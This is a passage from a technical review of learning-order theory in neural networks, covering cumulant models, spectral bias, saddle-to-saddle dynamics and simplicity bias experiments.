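The network had 512 hidden neurons and 128 inputs. When λ and ν were independent, it began to use the non-Gaussian signal only after a million steps or more. When ν was the sign of λ, it did so after about 10,000 steps, and the test error fell smoothly without plateaus, as it does on CIFAR-10.

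The correlation also makes v visible in the covariance matrix, so the network might have been learning only the covariance. Bardone and Goldt tested this by evaluating the network on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Its error on these data matched its error on the real task for about 10,000 steps, and then the two diverged. The covariance had apparently helped some neurons begin to align with v, after which they could use the higher-order cumulants along that direction.

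A similar effect occurs when the inputs have no structure and the difficulty lies in the target function. Suppose each coordinate is +1 or −1 at random. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is a staircase, because a network can learn x₁ first from its average effect, then x₂ through its product with x₁, and then x₃ through its product with both. The target x₁x₂x₃ has no such steps, because no single coordinate or pair is correlated with the label. The leap of a target is the largest number of new coordinates the network has to find at once when it learns the terms in the best order. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 3 for x₁x₂x₃ alone.

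Leap complexity extends the information exponent to targets with several hidden directions. Damian and colleagues report that Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz proved in 2023 that SGD can learn some such targets with about d^(leap − 1) samples, or a number proportional to d when the leap is 1. The largest gap between a function's steps matters more than its overall degree, so a high-degree function with all the intermediate steps can be easier to learn than a lower-degree function without them.

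Bardone and Goldt connected the two settings with the target

y = He₁(m·x) + He₂(u·x) + He₄(v·x)

on Gaussian inputs. A two-layer network learned the three directions one after another, as in the mixed cumulant model with independent variables. Adding the product (u·x)(v·x) to the target made v much quicker to learn. Once some neurons point along u, this product contains a part that is linear in v·x, so it provides the missing step. Correlating the inputs along u and v also helped. In the mixed cumulant model, the link between λ and ν has the same function, but it lies in the data rather than in the target.

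The evidence that photographs contain links of this kind is only indirect. The smooth learning curve on CIFAR-10 resembles the one for correlated variables, but other processes, such as many directions with slightly different plateaus, could also smooth a curve. The texture experiments of Ricci and colleagues, in which natural amplitudes sped up learning from the phases, fit the idea better.

Correlation makes the pace of learning realistic, but it also weakens the explanation of the order, because both directions now need the same number of samples up to constant factors. Some of the order remains, since the neuron first moves towards v using the covariance and only then uses the cumulants in that direction. The gap between the two stages now depends on details such as the strength of the correlation, rather than on a different power of d.

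Pretrained networks are also difficult for this theory to explain. In the theory, the delay comes from the tiny overlap at a random start, and it disappears once a neuron points roughly in the right direction. The ResNet18 that Refinetti and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet presumably had filters for edges and other non-Gaussian patterns before it saw CIFAR-10, yet it too showed the early match with Gaussian data. The theory could account for this if the useful directions in CIFAR-10 differ enough from those in ImageNet, or if the new output layer has to learn from the existing features in its own order.

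## Theory of spectral bias: why some functions are fitted faster

Networks can learn some patterns before others even if their hidden neurons don't need to align with a particular direction in the input. When the weights hardly move, a network acts as a linear model with fixed features and learns each component of the target function at its own speed. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the components that depend on higher-order statistics are slower to learn. On photographs, those components are not always slower.

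### Learning speeds in the kernel regime

For weights θ near their starting values θ₀, the output of a network is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) contains one number per weight and does not change during training, so this is a linear model with one fixed feature per weight. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) explains that the approximation is accurate when the gradients change little over the distance the weights must travel to fit the data. Very wide networks can satisfy this condition if their weights start at suitable sizes, because each weight then needs to move only slightly.

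If the loss is half the average squared error, gradient flow changes the output at x by

df(x)/dt = η E[ K(x, x′) (f*(x′) − f(x′)) ],

where f* is the target function and K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀) is the neural tangent kernel, the strength with which a correction at x′ alters the output at x. An eigenfunction φᵢ of the kernel is a function that this averaging merely rescales:

E[ K(x, x′) φᵢ(x′) ] = λᵢ φᵢ(x).

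One can write the remaining error, f* − f, as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients aᵢ. The equation then splits into a separate one for each coefficient, daᵢ/dt = −ηλᵢaᵢ, with the solution

aᵢ(t) = aᵢ(0) exp(−ηλᵢt).

A component with eigenvalue 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as long to learn as one with eigenvalue 1. The components don't interact, so there is no equivalent of the staircase.

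A linear model of the pixels has the kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′. If the inputs have mean zero, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the coordinates along the principal directions of the data, and its eigenvalues are the variances along those directions. This is why the perceptron adjusted to the covariance at different speeds in different directions.

In text, the same kernel equals 1 if two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and the eigenvalue for a token is its frequency. A linear model with one feature per pair of tokens also learns each pair at a speed proportional to its frequency. In this simple case, spectral bias is the same as learning frequent patterns faster, which Biderman and colleagues proposed as an alternative explanation.

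### Experiments with waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues introduced the term "spectral bias" in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15, ..., 50 cycles between 0 and 1. Every 100 steps, they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained. The slow waves appeared first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. The network saw all 200 data points at every step, so random batches cannot explain this order. However, they used the Adam optimiser, to which the exponential rule does not strictly apply.

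Measuring every frequency is impractical for images with hundreds of pixels, so the researchers tested for spectral bias indirectly, using MNIST digits. They labelled two classes of digits 0 and 1, added a wave of the form β sin(k‖x‖) to the training labels, and measured the error on held-out digits with the original labels. Low-frequency waves increased this error, while high-frequency waves hardly changed its lowest value, which the network reached early in training, before it began to fit the wave.

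In another experiment, the inputs lay on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, and the target was a sum of waves along the curve. Fast waves became easier to learn as the number of petals increased. With 20 petals, the distance from the centre rises and falls 20 times in one trip around the curve, so a network can produce a 20-cycle wave by computing that distance, which varies slowly across the plane. How fast a target varies across the plane therefore depends on where the inputs lie. Kernel eigenfunctions take this into account because their definition averages over the data.

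The theory from Rahaman and colleagues gave only an upper bound on the strength of high-frequency components in a ReLU network. The bound depends on the size of the weights, which grow gradually. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) gave actual rates for very wide, shallow networks. In these networks, the time to learn a wave grows as the square of its frequency, so a wave of 50 cycles takes 100 times as long as one of 5. The paper also showed that two-layer networks without bias terms cannot represent odd frequencies, so a low-frequency wave is not always easy to learn.

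*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines the bias more broadly, through the eigenfunctions of a general operator, with waves as one example.

### From frequency to statistical order

A wave that completes k cycles around a circle is a polynomial of degree k in the coordinates. For example, the point at angle θ has coordinates x₁ = cos θ and x₂ = sin θ, and the wave cos 2θ equals x₁² − x₂², which has degree 2. On a sphere in more dimensions, polynomials called spherical harmonics take the place of waves.

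The degree of a polynomial limits which statistics it can use. The average squared error of a polynomial p is

E[y²] − 2E[y p(x)] + E[p(x)²].

If p has degree k, the middle term contains correlations of the label with products of at most k inputs, such as E[y x₁x₂] for k = 2. When the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, each correlation is half the difference between the corresponding moments of the two classes. A linear p can therefore use a difference in the class means, and a quadratic p can also use a difference in the second moments. The earlier example with three coordinates of ±1 requires degree 3.

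Degree and order do not match exactly because the last term contains products of up to 2k inputs, so even a linear classifier uses the covariance.

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) shows why higher degrees have smaller eigenvalues. Rotating both inputs together does not change the value of many common kernels, including those of very wide fully connected networks. If the inputs are also spread evenly in all directions, all spherical harmonics of degree k have the same eigenvalue. There are roughly dᵏ/k! of these harmonics in d dimensions, and the eigenvalues across all degrees sum to a fixed total, the average of K(x, x), so each eigenvalue at degree k is of order d⁻ᵏ. The table gives the result for d = 100, omitting constants from the last two columns.

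| Degree | Number of functions | Eigenvalue | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10⁻² | 10² |
| 2 | about 5,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 3 | about 170,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ |

*The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods* (Ghosh, Mei and Yu, 2021) proved that when the inputs are uniform on a sphere, the model is close to the best polynomial approximation of degree k at training times well between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹.

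The amount of data sets a similar limit. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that kernel methods with between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹ samples can fit at most a polynomial of degree k. Ghosh and colleagues showed how the two limits combine. The test error first follows that of a model with unlimited data, then stops falling once the model has learned the highest degree its sample supports. The model with unlimited data goes on to learn higher degrees.

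CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, which is more than d but far fewer than d². If photographs spread evenly in all directions, such a kernel could learn only a linear function of them. Building symmetry into the kernel relaxes this limit somewhat. For targets that are unchanged by cyclic shifts of the input, Ghosh and colleagues found that a kernel with the same symmetry needs about d times fewer samples at each degree. Training time still grows by a factor of d per degree.

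This theory could explain the early success of the Gaussian clones. If a clone has the same mean and covariance in each class as the real data, then single inputs and products of two inputs have the same correlations with the label in both datasets. If the kernel's eigenfunctions are also nearly the same on both, a model trained on either dataset will learn the same linear and quadratic components. The two models will differ only once they begin to learn cubic components.

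The part of the theory about sample size does not require gradient descent. Canatar and colleagues analysed the exact solution of kernel regression, which can be computed without training steps, and found that it captures components with larger eigenvalues from fewer samples.

How easily a function is learned depends on the target as well as the kernel. Canatar and colleagues compared two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for both, but kernel regression needed fewer examples to learn the 0-versus-1 task, whose target had more of its content in the leading eigenfunctions. A low-degree component can also be fast to learn but contribute little because the target hardly contains it, as may be the case for the class means of the house-number images.

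### Uneven variance

The ranking by degree depends on equal variance in every direction, and photographs are far from that. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, proposed a formula for unequal variances:

λ = cₖ × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × …

Here γᵢ is the variance along the ith principal direction, αᵢ is the degree of the polynomial in that direction, k is the total degree, and cₖ depends on the kernel. The eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials, one for each direction. The researchers proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. In other cases, they treated it as an approximation to test.

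Suppose a photograph has two coarse patterns, A with variance 1 and B with variance 0.5, and a fine texture C with variance 0.005. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), the constant cₖ is proportional to σ⁻²ᵏ. If σ² = 10, each additional degree divides the eigenvalue by 10, apart from the effect of the variances. In the table, A² stands for the degree-2 Hermite polynomial along A, and so on.

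| Component | Degree | Eigenvalue relative to A | Learning time relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A² | 2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| A × B | 2 | 0.05 | 20 |
| A³ | 3 | 0.01 | 100 |
| C | 1 | 0.005 | 200 |
| A⁴ | 4 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| C² | 2 | 0.0000025 | 400,000 |

The model always learns lower-degree functions first within a single direction, but the order can reverse across directions. In this example, it learns a cubic function of A before a linear function of C.

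Karkada and colleagues used the formula to predict the test error of kernel regression at different sample sizes on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet. They needed only the covariance of the images and a decomposition of the target into polynomials. Assuming equal variance in every direction changed the predictions considerably, so the differences in variance are too large to ignore.

The formula fails if the kernel is too narrow compared with the spread of the data, or if the data are too far from Gaussian, although the researchers have no precise measure of the latter. For less smooth kernels, including those of ReLU networks, the variance of the data must also be spread over many directions. The formula matched experiments well on CIFAR-10, less well on SVHN and MNIST, and worst on a table of mushroom characteristics.

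Where the formula holds, the covariance alone determines the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions, so the higher-order cumulants of the pooled images have almost no effect on the learning speeds. But differences in higher-order statistics between the classes still determine how much of each polynomial the target contains.

### Fine patterns and fast functions

"Frequency" can mean spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image, or function frequency, which is how quickly a network's output varies as the whole image changes. A weighted sum of pixels that detects a fine checkerboard responds to a high spatial frequency, but its function frequency is low because it is a linear function of the image. An output that rises and falls several times as the average brightness increases has a high function frequency, although it depends only on the lowest spatial frequency.

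In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) measured function frequency in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and examined how it relates to image frequency. The classifiers showed spectral bias, which was sensitive to the low spatial frequencies common in natural images. Input variance is one possible link between function frequency and image frequency. Fine patterns usually vary less than coarse ones, so an output that depends on a fine pattern has to change steeply to separate the classes. In the kernel regime, such a steep function has a small eigenvalue.

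A low-order statistic can therefore be slow to learn. Suppose two classes of Gaussian images have the same mean and differ only in the strength of texture C, which has variance 0.0025 in one class and 0.0075 in the other. The classes differ at order 2, and a classifier needs C² to separate them. Suppose two other classes have the same variance along A but different fourth-order cumulants, so a classifier needs A⁴. Learning the second-order difference takes 400 times as long as learning the fourth-order one, according to the formula. A real texture would involve many directions, but combining several with the same low variance does not increase the eigenvalue.

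This example is calculated from the formula, and the experiments on statistical order do not test it directly. Even Ricci and colleagues' cotton and lace experiment combined all spatial frequencies. A more direct test would compare a covariance difference in a low-variance direction with a higher-order difference in a high-variance direction. If spectral bias is the main cause, rescaling the images to give every direction the same variance should make the covariance difference easier to learn than the higher-order one.

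The kernel calculation assumes fixed features, so it does not cover the perceptron trained on two rectangles, whose straight boundary turned in response to fourth-order cumulants. The perceptron's features are given by the gradient of its output with respect to its weights, σ′(w·x)x, which changes as the weights grow.

### Networks whose features change

If the inputs are spread evenly in d = 100 dimensions, a model with fixed features needs about d⁴ samples, or 100 million, to learn a component of degree 4. The networks trained by Székely and colleagues needed only about d², or 10,000, to detect a fourth-order signal. The kernel regime, in which features stay fixed, therefore cannot explain how networks learn higher-order cumulants from so few samples, but it might still predict the order in which they learn them.

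Karkada and colleagues tested this with three-layer ReLU networks whose features changed during training. They confirmed this by checking that the first layer's weights had become concentrated on the input directions that the target depends on. Each network learned a single Hermite polynomial, either of Gaussian inputs or of CIFAR-5m images, and they recorded the number of steps until the squared error fell to 0.1. The number of steps times the step size was proportional to λ^(−1/2), whereas the kernel regime predicts λ⁻¹. Polynomials with larger eigenvalues were still learned first, but the differences in time were much smaller. In the example above, C² would take about 630 times as long to learn as A, rather than 400,000 times.

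The relation held when the researchers varied the depth, width, learning rate, batch size and input variances. It changed when they rescaled the output to control how far the features moved. With almost fixed features, the time was again proportional to λ⁻¹. With stronger feature learning than in the main experiments, it was roughly proportional to λ^(−0.4), although they suspect this exponent depends on other settings.

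On evenly spread inputs, where λ is of order d⁻ᵏ, a time proportional to λ^(−1/2) grows by a factor of √d with each degree. The single-neuron theory gives the same factor for orders above 2, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, even though it models a neuron learning a direction rather than a fixed kernel.

Each of these networks had only one polynomial to learn, so the experiment did not test targets that contain several. In a network that changes its features, learning a quadratic component along one direction could make a quartic component along the same direction much faster to learn. Correlated signals had a similar effect in the mixed cumulant model.

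## Theory of small initial weights: learning in stages between saddle points

Networks that change their features can also learn in stages when all their weights start close to zero. Each layer multiplies the output of the one before it, so small weights in one layer also shrink the gradients of the others. The weights grow slowly at first and then faster, and the network learns the strongest pattern in the data well before the rest. This gives a clear order of learning, but in the best-understood cases the network is learning directions or hidden units in order, not statistics.

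### Two linear layers

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the simplest case, a two-layer network with no activation function. The network computes W₂W₁x, so it can represent only linear functions, but its training equations are non-linear because the two weight matrices multiply each other. The inputs are whitened, meaning they have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and so are uncorrelated.

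Training then depends on the data only through the matrix E[yxᵀ], which contains the correlation of every output with every input. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each of which links one input direction to one output direction with a strength s. If the initial weights line up with these directions, the modes do not affect one another.

Let b be the weight of a mode in the first layer and c its weight in the second, so that the network reproduces the mode with strength a = bc. For half the average squared error, gradient flow gives

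db/dt = c(s − a) and dc/dt = b(s − a),

with time in units of 1/η. The difference b² − c² never changes, so if b and c start equal, they stay equal. In that case b² + c² = 2a, and

da/dt = (b² + c²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a).

The factor a makes growth proportional to what the network has already learned. While a is small, it grows like e²ˢᵗ, and it levels off as it approaches s. A mode that starts at a₀ reaches half its strength at

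t ≈ ln(s/a₀) / (2s).

For a₀ = 0.0001, this is about 1.3 for a mode of strength 4 and about 4.6 for a mode of strength 1. The table is for a network that has to learn both modes.

| Time | Strong mode (target 4) | Weak mode (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 8.50 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0007 | 7.43 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.005 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
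| 6 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 0.002 |

Between times 2 and 3 the loss hardly changes, because the network is close to a point where the strong mode is fully learned and the weak mode is still zero. At that point, b and c are both exactly zero for the weak mode, so their derivatives are also zero and gradient flow would never leave. The point is a saddle because increasing b and c together would lower the loss. The starting weights are close to another saddle, where both modes are zero.

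A single linear layer does not go through these stages. Its equation is da/dt = s − a, so both modes, starting from zero, reach half strength at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.7. The order in the two-layer network therefore comes from multiplying the layers, and modes with a stronger correlation between inputs and outputs are learned first. A linear model with fixed features instead learns the directions of highest input variance first.

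The size of the initial weights controls how distinct the stages are. With a₀ = 10⁻⁸, the two modes reach half strength at times of about 2.5 and 9.2. With a₀ = 0.1, these times are about 0.5 and 1.1, and the plateau almost disappears.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended this theory to ReLU, convolutional and attention-based networks. They treat a layer as a sum of units, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. They consider a solution simple if the architecture can express it with few units.

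Saddles in a wide network can be constructed from the best fit of a narrower one. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its best fit, so its gradient is zero, and the neuron's output weight is 6. A network with two neurons computes the same function, and so makes the same errors, if both neurons have the original input weights and their output weights are 4 and 2. The gradients of its output weights are the same as in the narrow network, and those of its input weights are 4/6 and 2/6 of the original ones, so all of them are still zero. Adding a neuron whose weights are all zero also keeps the gradient at zero, provided that such a neuron outputs zero.

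Repeating these steps embeds any stationary point of a narrow network in a network of any greater width. Under mild conditions, the best fit of the narrow network becomes a saddle in the wider one, where the extra units can still lower the loss. Zhang and colleagues credit both constructions to Fukumizu and Amari (2000) and add others for units with special properties. For ReLU, for example, the new neuron's input weights can be any positive multiple of an existing neuron's.

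The theory also uses invariant manifolds, which are sets of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once it is inside. If two neurons have identical weights, they have identical gradients, so they stay identical. A neuron with zero weights stays at zero if its output is zero, and if two ReLU neurons have proportional weights, those weights stay proportional. On such a manifold, a network with a thousand neurons can behave exactly like one with two.

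These manifolds contain paths from one saddle to the next. If a small push away from a saddle makes exactly one more unit effective, training continues on the manifold of networks with that number of effective units and converges to a stationary point there, usually another saddle. Linear networks then gain one rank at a time, ReLU networks one kink at a time, and attention models one head at a time.

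However, a random push would free many units at once, so the theory also has to explain why real training stays close to the narrow manifolds.

### Two reasons why one unit emerges at a time

Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms, and which one applies depends on how a unit's output varies with its input weights. If the output is linear in those weights, the data separate the directions because stronger modes grow faster. While the weights are close to zero, those along a mode of strength s grow like eˢᵗ in every neuron. When the strongest mode reaches a size of about 1, the others have reached only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where ε is the size of the initial weights and s₁ and s₂ are the two largest strengths. For ε = 0.01 and strengths of 4 and 1, this is about 0.03. Nearly all the weight then lies along one direction, so the wide network acts as if it had one unit. An optimiser such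 as Muon, which gives the directions of an update roughly equal size, should weaken this separation.

This calculation also fills a gap in the solution by Saxe and colleagues. They assumed that the weights were aligned with the modes from the start, whereas small random weights become aligned during the first stage.

If the output is quadratic in the input weights, as in linear self-attention, where a head multiplies its key weights by its query weights, the initial values separate the units. A simplified version of the growth equation is dv/dt = v², with the solution

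v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t).

If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the larger one reaches 1 at t = 99, when the smaller one has reached only about 0.04. The ratio between them has grown from 1.25 to about 26, whereas exponential growth at equal rates would have kept it at 1.25. Zhang and colleagues point out that separation by the data produces low-rank weights, in which many units share a few directions, while separation by the initial values produces sparse weights, in which only a few units are large.

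The two mechanisms also lead to different predictions, which simulations confirmed. Adding neurons to a linear network barely changed its plateaus, because all the neurons follow the same modes. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened its plateaus, because with more random draws the largest initial values lie closer together. When all modes had the same strength, the linear network had only its initial plateau and then learned all the modes at once, while the attention model's plateaus became shorter but did not disappear.

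Larger random initial weights also shortened the plateaus, although networks with intermediate initial weights still learned roughly from simple to complex. The smooth learning curve that Bardone and Goldt found on CIFAR-10 is not decisive evidence against this theory, because intermediate initial weights, or many modes of similar strength, could hide the stages.

Learning in stages does not strictly require starting near zero. Zhang and colleagues also gave linear networks large initial weights of low rank, plus a small perturbation. The loss fell immediately and showed plateaus only later. Such a start is far from a saddle but close to an invariant manifold. In principle, this could help explain the result Refinetti and colleagues got with a pretrained ResNet18, whose starting weights were also large and correlated. But there is little reason to expect a network pretrained on ImageNet to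 lie near a manifold with only a few effective units, because it has already learned many different features.

The results on embedded stationary points and invariant manifolds are theorems that hold for networks of any depth, but the analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. According to Zhang and colleagues, the whole path has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, and only in the limit of vanishing initial weights. Proofs for other linear networks either assume favourable initial weights or cover the path only as far as the first saddle after the start. It is also unknown how close to a manifold the weights must be for training to approach the next saddle before drifting away.

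### The first escape in ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, the strongest results concern the departure from zero. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied two-layer classifiers with a slightly smoothed ReLU. While the weights are tiny, the network's output is almost zero, so the neurons do not yet influence one another. Each neuron climbs the same function,

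G(u) = E[ y φ(u·x) ],

apart from a constant factor, where φ is the activation function. This is the correlation between the label and the output of a neuron with input weights u.

They proved that the neurons that become prominent cluster around the directions where G is largest in absolute value. The other neurons grow so slowly that they hardly affect the network's decision. The number of these directions depends on the data, not on the network's width. Under a further mild condition, the network keeps behaving like one with a single neuron per direction until its weights reach a constant size. Unlike earlier proofs, this one doesn't require the classes to be linearly separable.

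This result does not favour low-order statistics. In the earlier example, two classes share a mean and covariance, but one is Gaussian and the other is a fair coin along a single hidden direction. A ReLU neuron pointing in that direction has an average output of about 0.40 on the Gaussian class and 0.50 on the other. No other direction separates the averages as much. With enough neurons and data, and small enough initial weights, the theorem therefore implies that the first neurons to emerge detect a difference that does not appear in the mean or covariance. Small initial weights do not delay the learning of higher orders in this case. In high dimensions, the delay comes from the tiny overlap between a random neuron and the hidden direction, as in the theory of signal strength.

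Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, examined networks with many layers. When the weights are near zero, their relative sizes change much faster than their overall scale, so they settle into an escape direction, a fixed pattern that then grows without changing shape. They proved that in the fastest-growing of these patterns, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the second singular value of the weight matrix is at most about ℓ^(−1/4) times the first. This bound tightens slowly with depth. Ignoring constants, it allows a ratio of 1/2 in layer 16 and 1/3 in layer 81.

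The first few layers are an exception. Bantzis and colleagues constructed a small data set for which the fastest escape needs a first layer of rank two, followed by layers of rank one. A deep ReLU network can therefore compute a fairly complicated function of its inputs and then pass a single number through the remaining layers. The researchers conjecture that each later saddle allows one or a few more such numbers, but their proof covers only the first escape.

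### From stages to orders of statistics

In a linear network with squared loss, the stages cannot correspond to learning statistics of increasing order, because training depends only on E[yxᵀ] and E[xxᵀ], as in the theory of the first updates. If a Gaussian clone has the same class means and covariances as the photographs, a linear network with the same initial weights will follow the same path on both and pass the same saddles at the same times.

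An MNIST experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows what these stages can look like with real images. They trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks to distinguish two digits, with one output per digit and initial weights of about one millionth. The loss dropped in two steps, and each drop coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first layer's weights. The plateau between the drops was longer for 3 and 5 than for 0 and 1. In the linear network, the strengths that govern the two plateaus were 4.62 and 1.38 for 3 and 5, and 4.20 and 3.90 for 0 and 1.

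With one output per digit, each row of E[yxᵀ] is the average image of one digit multiplied by that digit's frequency. Both strengths therefore come mainly from the class means. If the two digits look similar, the first stage probably reflects what their average images have in common, and the second reflects how they differ. The network passes through two stages, but it relies on the same low-order statistics in both.

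One task can also need more units than another but lower-order statistics. A linear map with 50 modes needs 50 units but only second-order statistics. A parity task, which extends the earlier three-coordinate example to a product of k coordinates chosen from a total of D, can need fewer units, but statistics of order lower than k are useless for it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) note in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that a number of neurons proportional to k can represent this rule, however large D is. But they proved, for a model of training with noisy gradients, that finding the right coordinates can require a far more varied set of neurons than representing the rule.

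One further assumption would link stages to orders. If the activation function has a power series around zero, a neuron with small input weights responds mainly through the lowest power of u·x. Zhang and colleagues use this to predict early training, provided that the statistic belonging to that power is not zero. As with the polynomials in the theory of spectral bias, a term of degree p can use a difference between the classes' moments of order p. If all of a neuron's weights have size r, they grow roughly as

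dr/dt = g rᵖ,

where g measures the size of that difference. The table shows how long r takes to grow from 0.01 to 1 when g = 1.

| Degree p | Statistic that drives the growth | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference in means | 5 |
| 2 | Difference in second moments | 99 |
| 3 | Difference in third moments | 5,000 |

Small initial weights would therefore separate the orders sharply if each order had its own neurons and their weights stayed small until the network began to learn that order. This argument uses the same expansion as the theory of the first updates, which holds for longer when the weights start small. Common activation functions do not guarantee that the neurons meet these conditions. Once the linear term has enlarged a neuron's weights, its higher-order terms are no longer negligible, and several orders can become important together. Tanh networks, for example, first develop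 rank-one weights, as the theory predicts. But tanh neurons whose weights are proportional to each other do not stay that way, so the theory does not predict what happens next.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves part of the link for deep networks with smooth activation functions and one output. The time of the first escape depends on the data through Γ, the length of the vector E[yx]. If r layers start with weights of size ε and the others start at a normal size, the escape time is proportional to 1/Γ for r = 1, to ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2, and to ε^−(r−2)/Γ for larger r. The layers that start at a normal size affect only the constant factors. Ignoring those factors, with ε = 0.01 and Γ = 1, the escape time is about 5 for two small layers and 10,000 for four.

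With two equally common classes, E[yx] depends only on the difference between the class means, so the first escape relies on first-order statistics. The theorem does not establish that second-order statistics are learned before third-order ones, and it does not apply when Γ is zero. Rawal and DeWeese also find that when the target depends on several directions, the network leaves the saddle along all of them together. This differs from the account of linear networks with several outputs, in which directions are learned one at a time.

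The loss of Rende and colleagues' factored-attention model plateaued at successive orders of interaction, which comes closer to a full ordering. But they designed the model's layers to add higher-order interactions, and ordinary networks are not designed this way. Leap complexity also describes movement between saddles, but it ranks the terms of a target by how many new coordinates each one requires.

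*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) connects stationary points directly to n-grams. In its task, each sequence comes from a different, randomly chosen n-gram source, so a transformer has to estimate the frequencies from the sequence itself. When the sources generated each token from the previous three, the test loss plateaued near the losses of predictors based on single tokens, pairs and triples.

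They attribute the pauses to errors that cancel. Suppose each token from the source depends on the previous two, but the model predicts from pair frequencies and so uses only the last one. The probability it assigns to "milk" after "tea" will be too high for some words before "tea" and too low for others, but right on average. The gradient for a weight is the average of each error times the weight's effect on the corresponding log-probability. If this effect depends only on the source and the last token, the errors cancel and the gradient is zero. Varre and colleagues constructed such solutions for n-grams of every length up to the true one in a simplified two-layer attention model. They proved that the gradient at these solutions approaches zero as the sequences become very long and the weights very large.

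In this non-linear result, the near-stationary points do correspond to orders of statistics. However, the proof does not show that gradient descent has to visit them in order of length. The points also lie at large weights, so small initial weights alone cannot explain why training passes close to them.

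## Explanations that do not depend on gradient descent

In the four theories of training, the order of learning comes from how gradient descent changes the weights. But networks might also learn low-order statistics first because these are more common in the data, because they take fewer samples to estimate, or because most weight settings produce simple functions. Any of these could favour low-order statistics under other training methods too.

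### Frequent and predictive patterns

Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks simply favour frequent patterns, but they do not test this. In images, as in text, combinations of more variables tend to be rarer. If each pixel in a black-and-white image has an independent 10 per cent chance of being white, the chance that two given pixels are both white is 1 per cent, and the chance that three given pixels are all white is 0.1 per cent.

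However, a classifier can only use patterns whose frequency differs between the classes. In the earlier example with three coordinates of ±1, any combination of values for two coordinates occurs in a quarter of the inputs in each class. A given combination for all three occurs in only an eighth of the inputs overall, but only these rarer combinations distinguish the classes. The explanation must therefore be about patterns that are both frequent and predictive.

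Biderman and colleagues also mention OpenFold, a model that predicts protein shapes. Its early predictions are roughly the best lower-dimensional projections of its final ones. This fits an explanation based on the data, since those dimensions account for most of the variation in the final shapes. The pattern also fits the theory of two-layer linear networks, in which the strongest modes grow first.

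A better test uses features that predict the label equally well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such data sets with 50 input coordinates, any one of which is enough for perfect accuracy. In the first coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the classes occupy five alternating slabs, and separating them takes four thresholds.

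To test which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some coordinates across the test inputs, which breaks their link with the label. They then scored how well the network's outputs separated the classes, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates left the score at 1.0, whereas shuffling the single-threshold coordinate reduced it to 0.5. This happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide fully connected network still did not use the slabs when there were 249 of them. Networks could learn from the slabs alone, reaching 100 per cent accuracy from the same number of examples when the researchers removed the single-threshold coordinate.

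The result was similar with real images. Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one tall picture, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four deep convolutional networks reached 100 per cent accuracy from the digits and ignored the photographs. One of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs.

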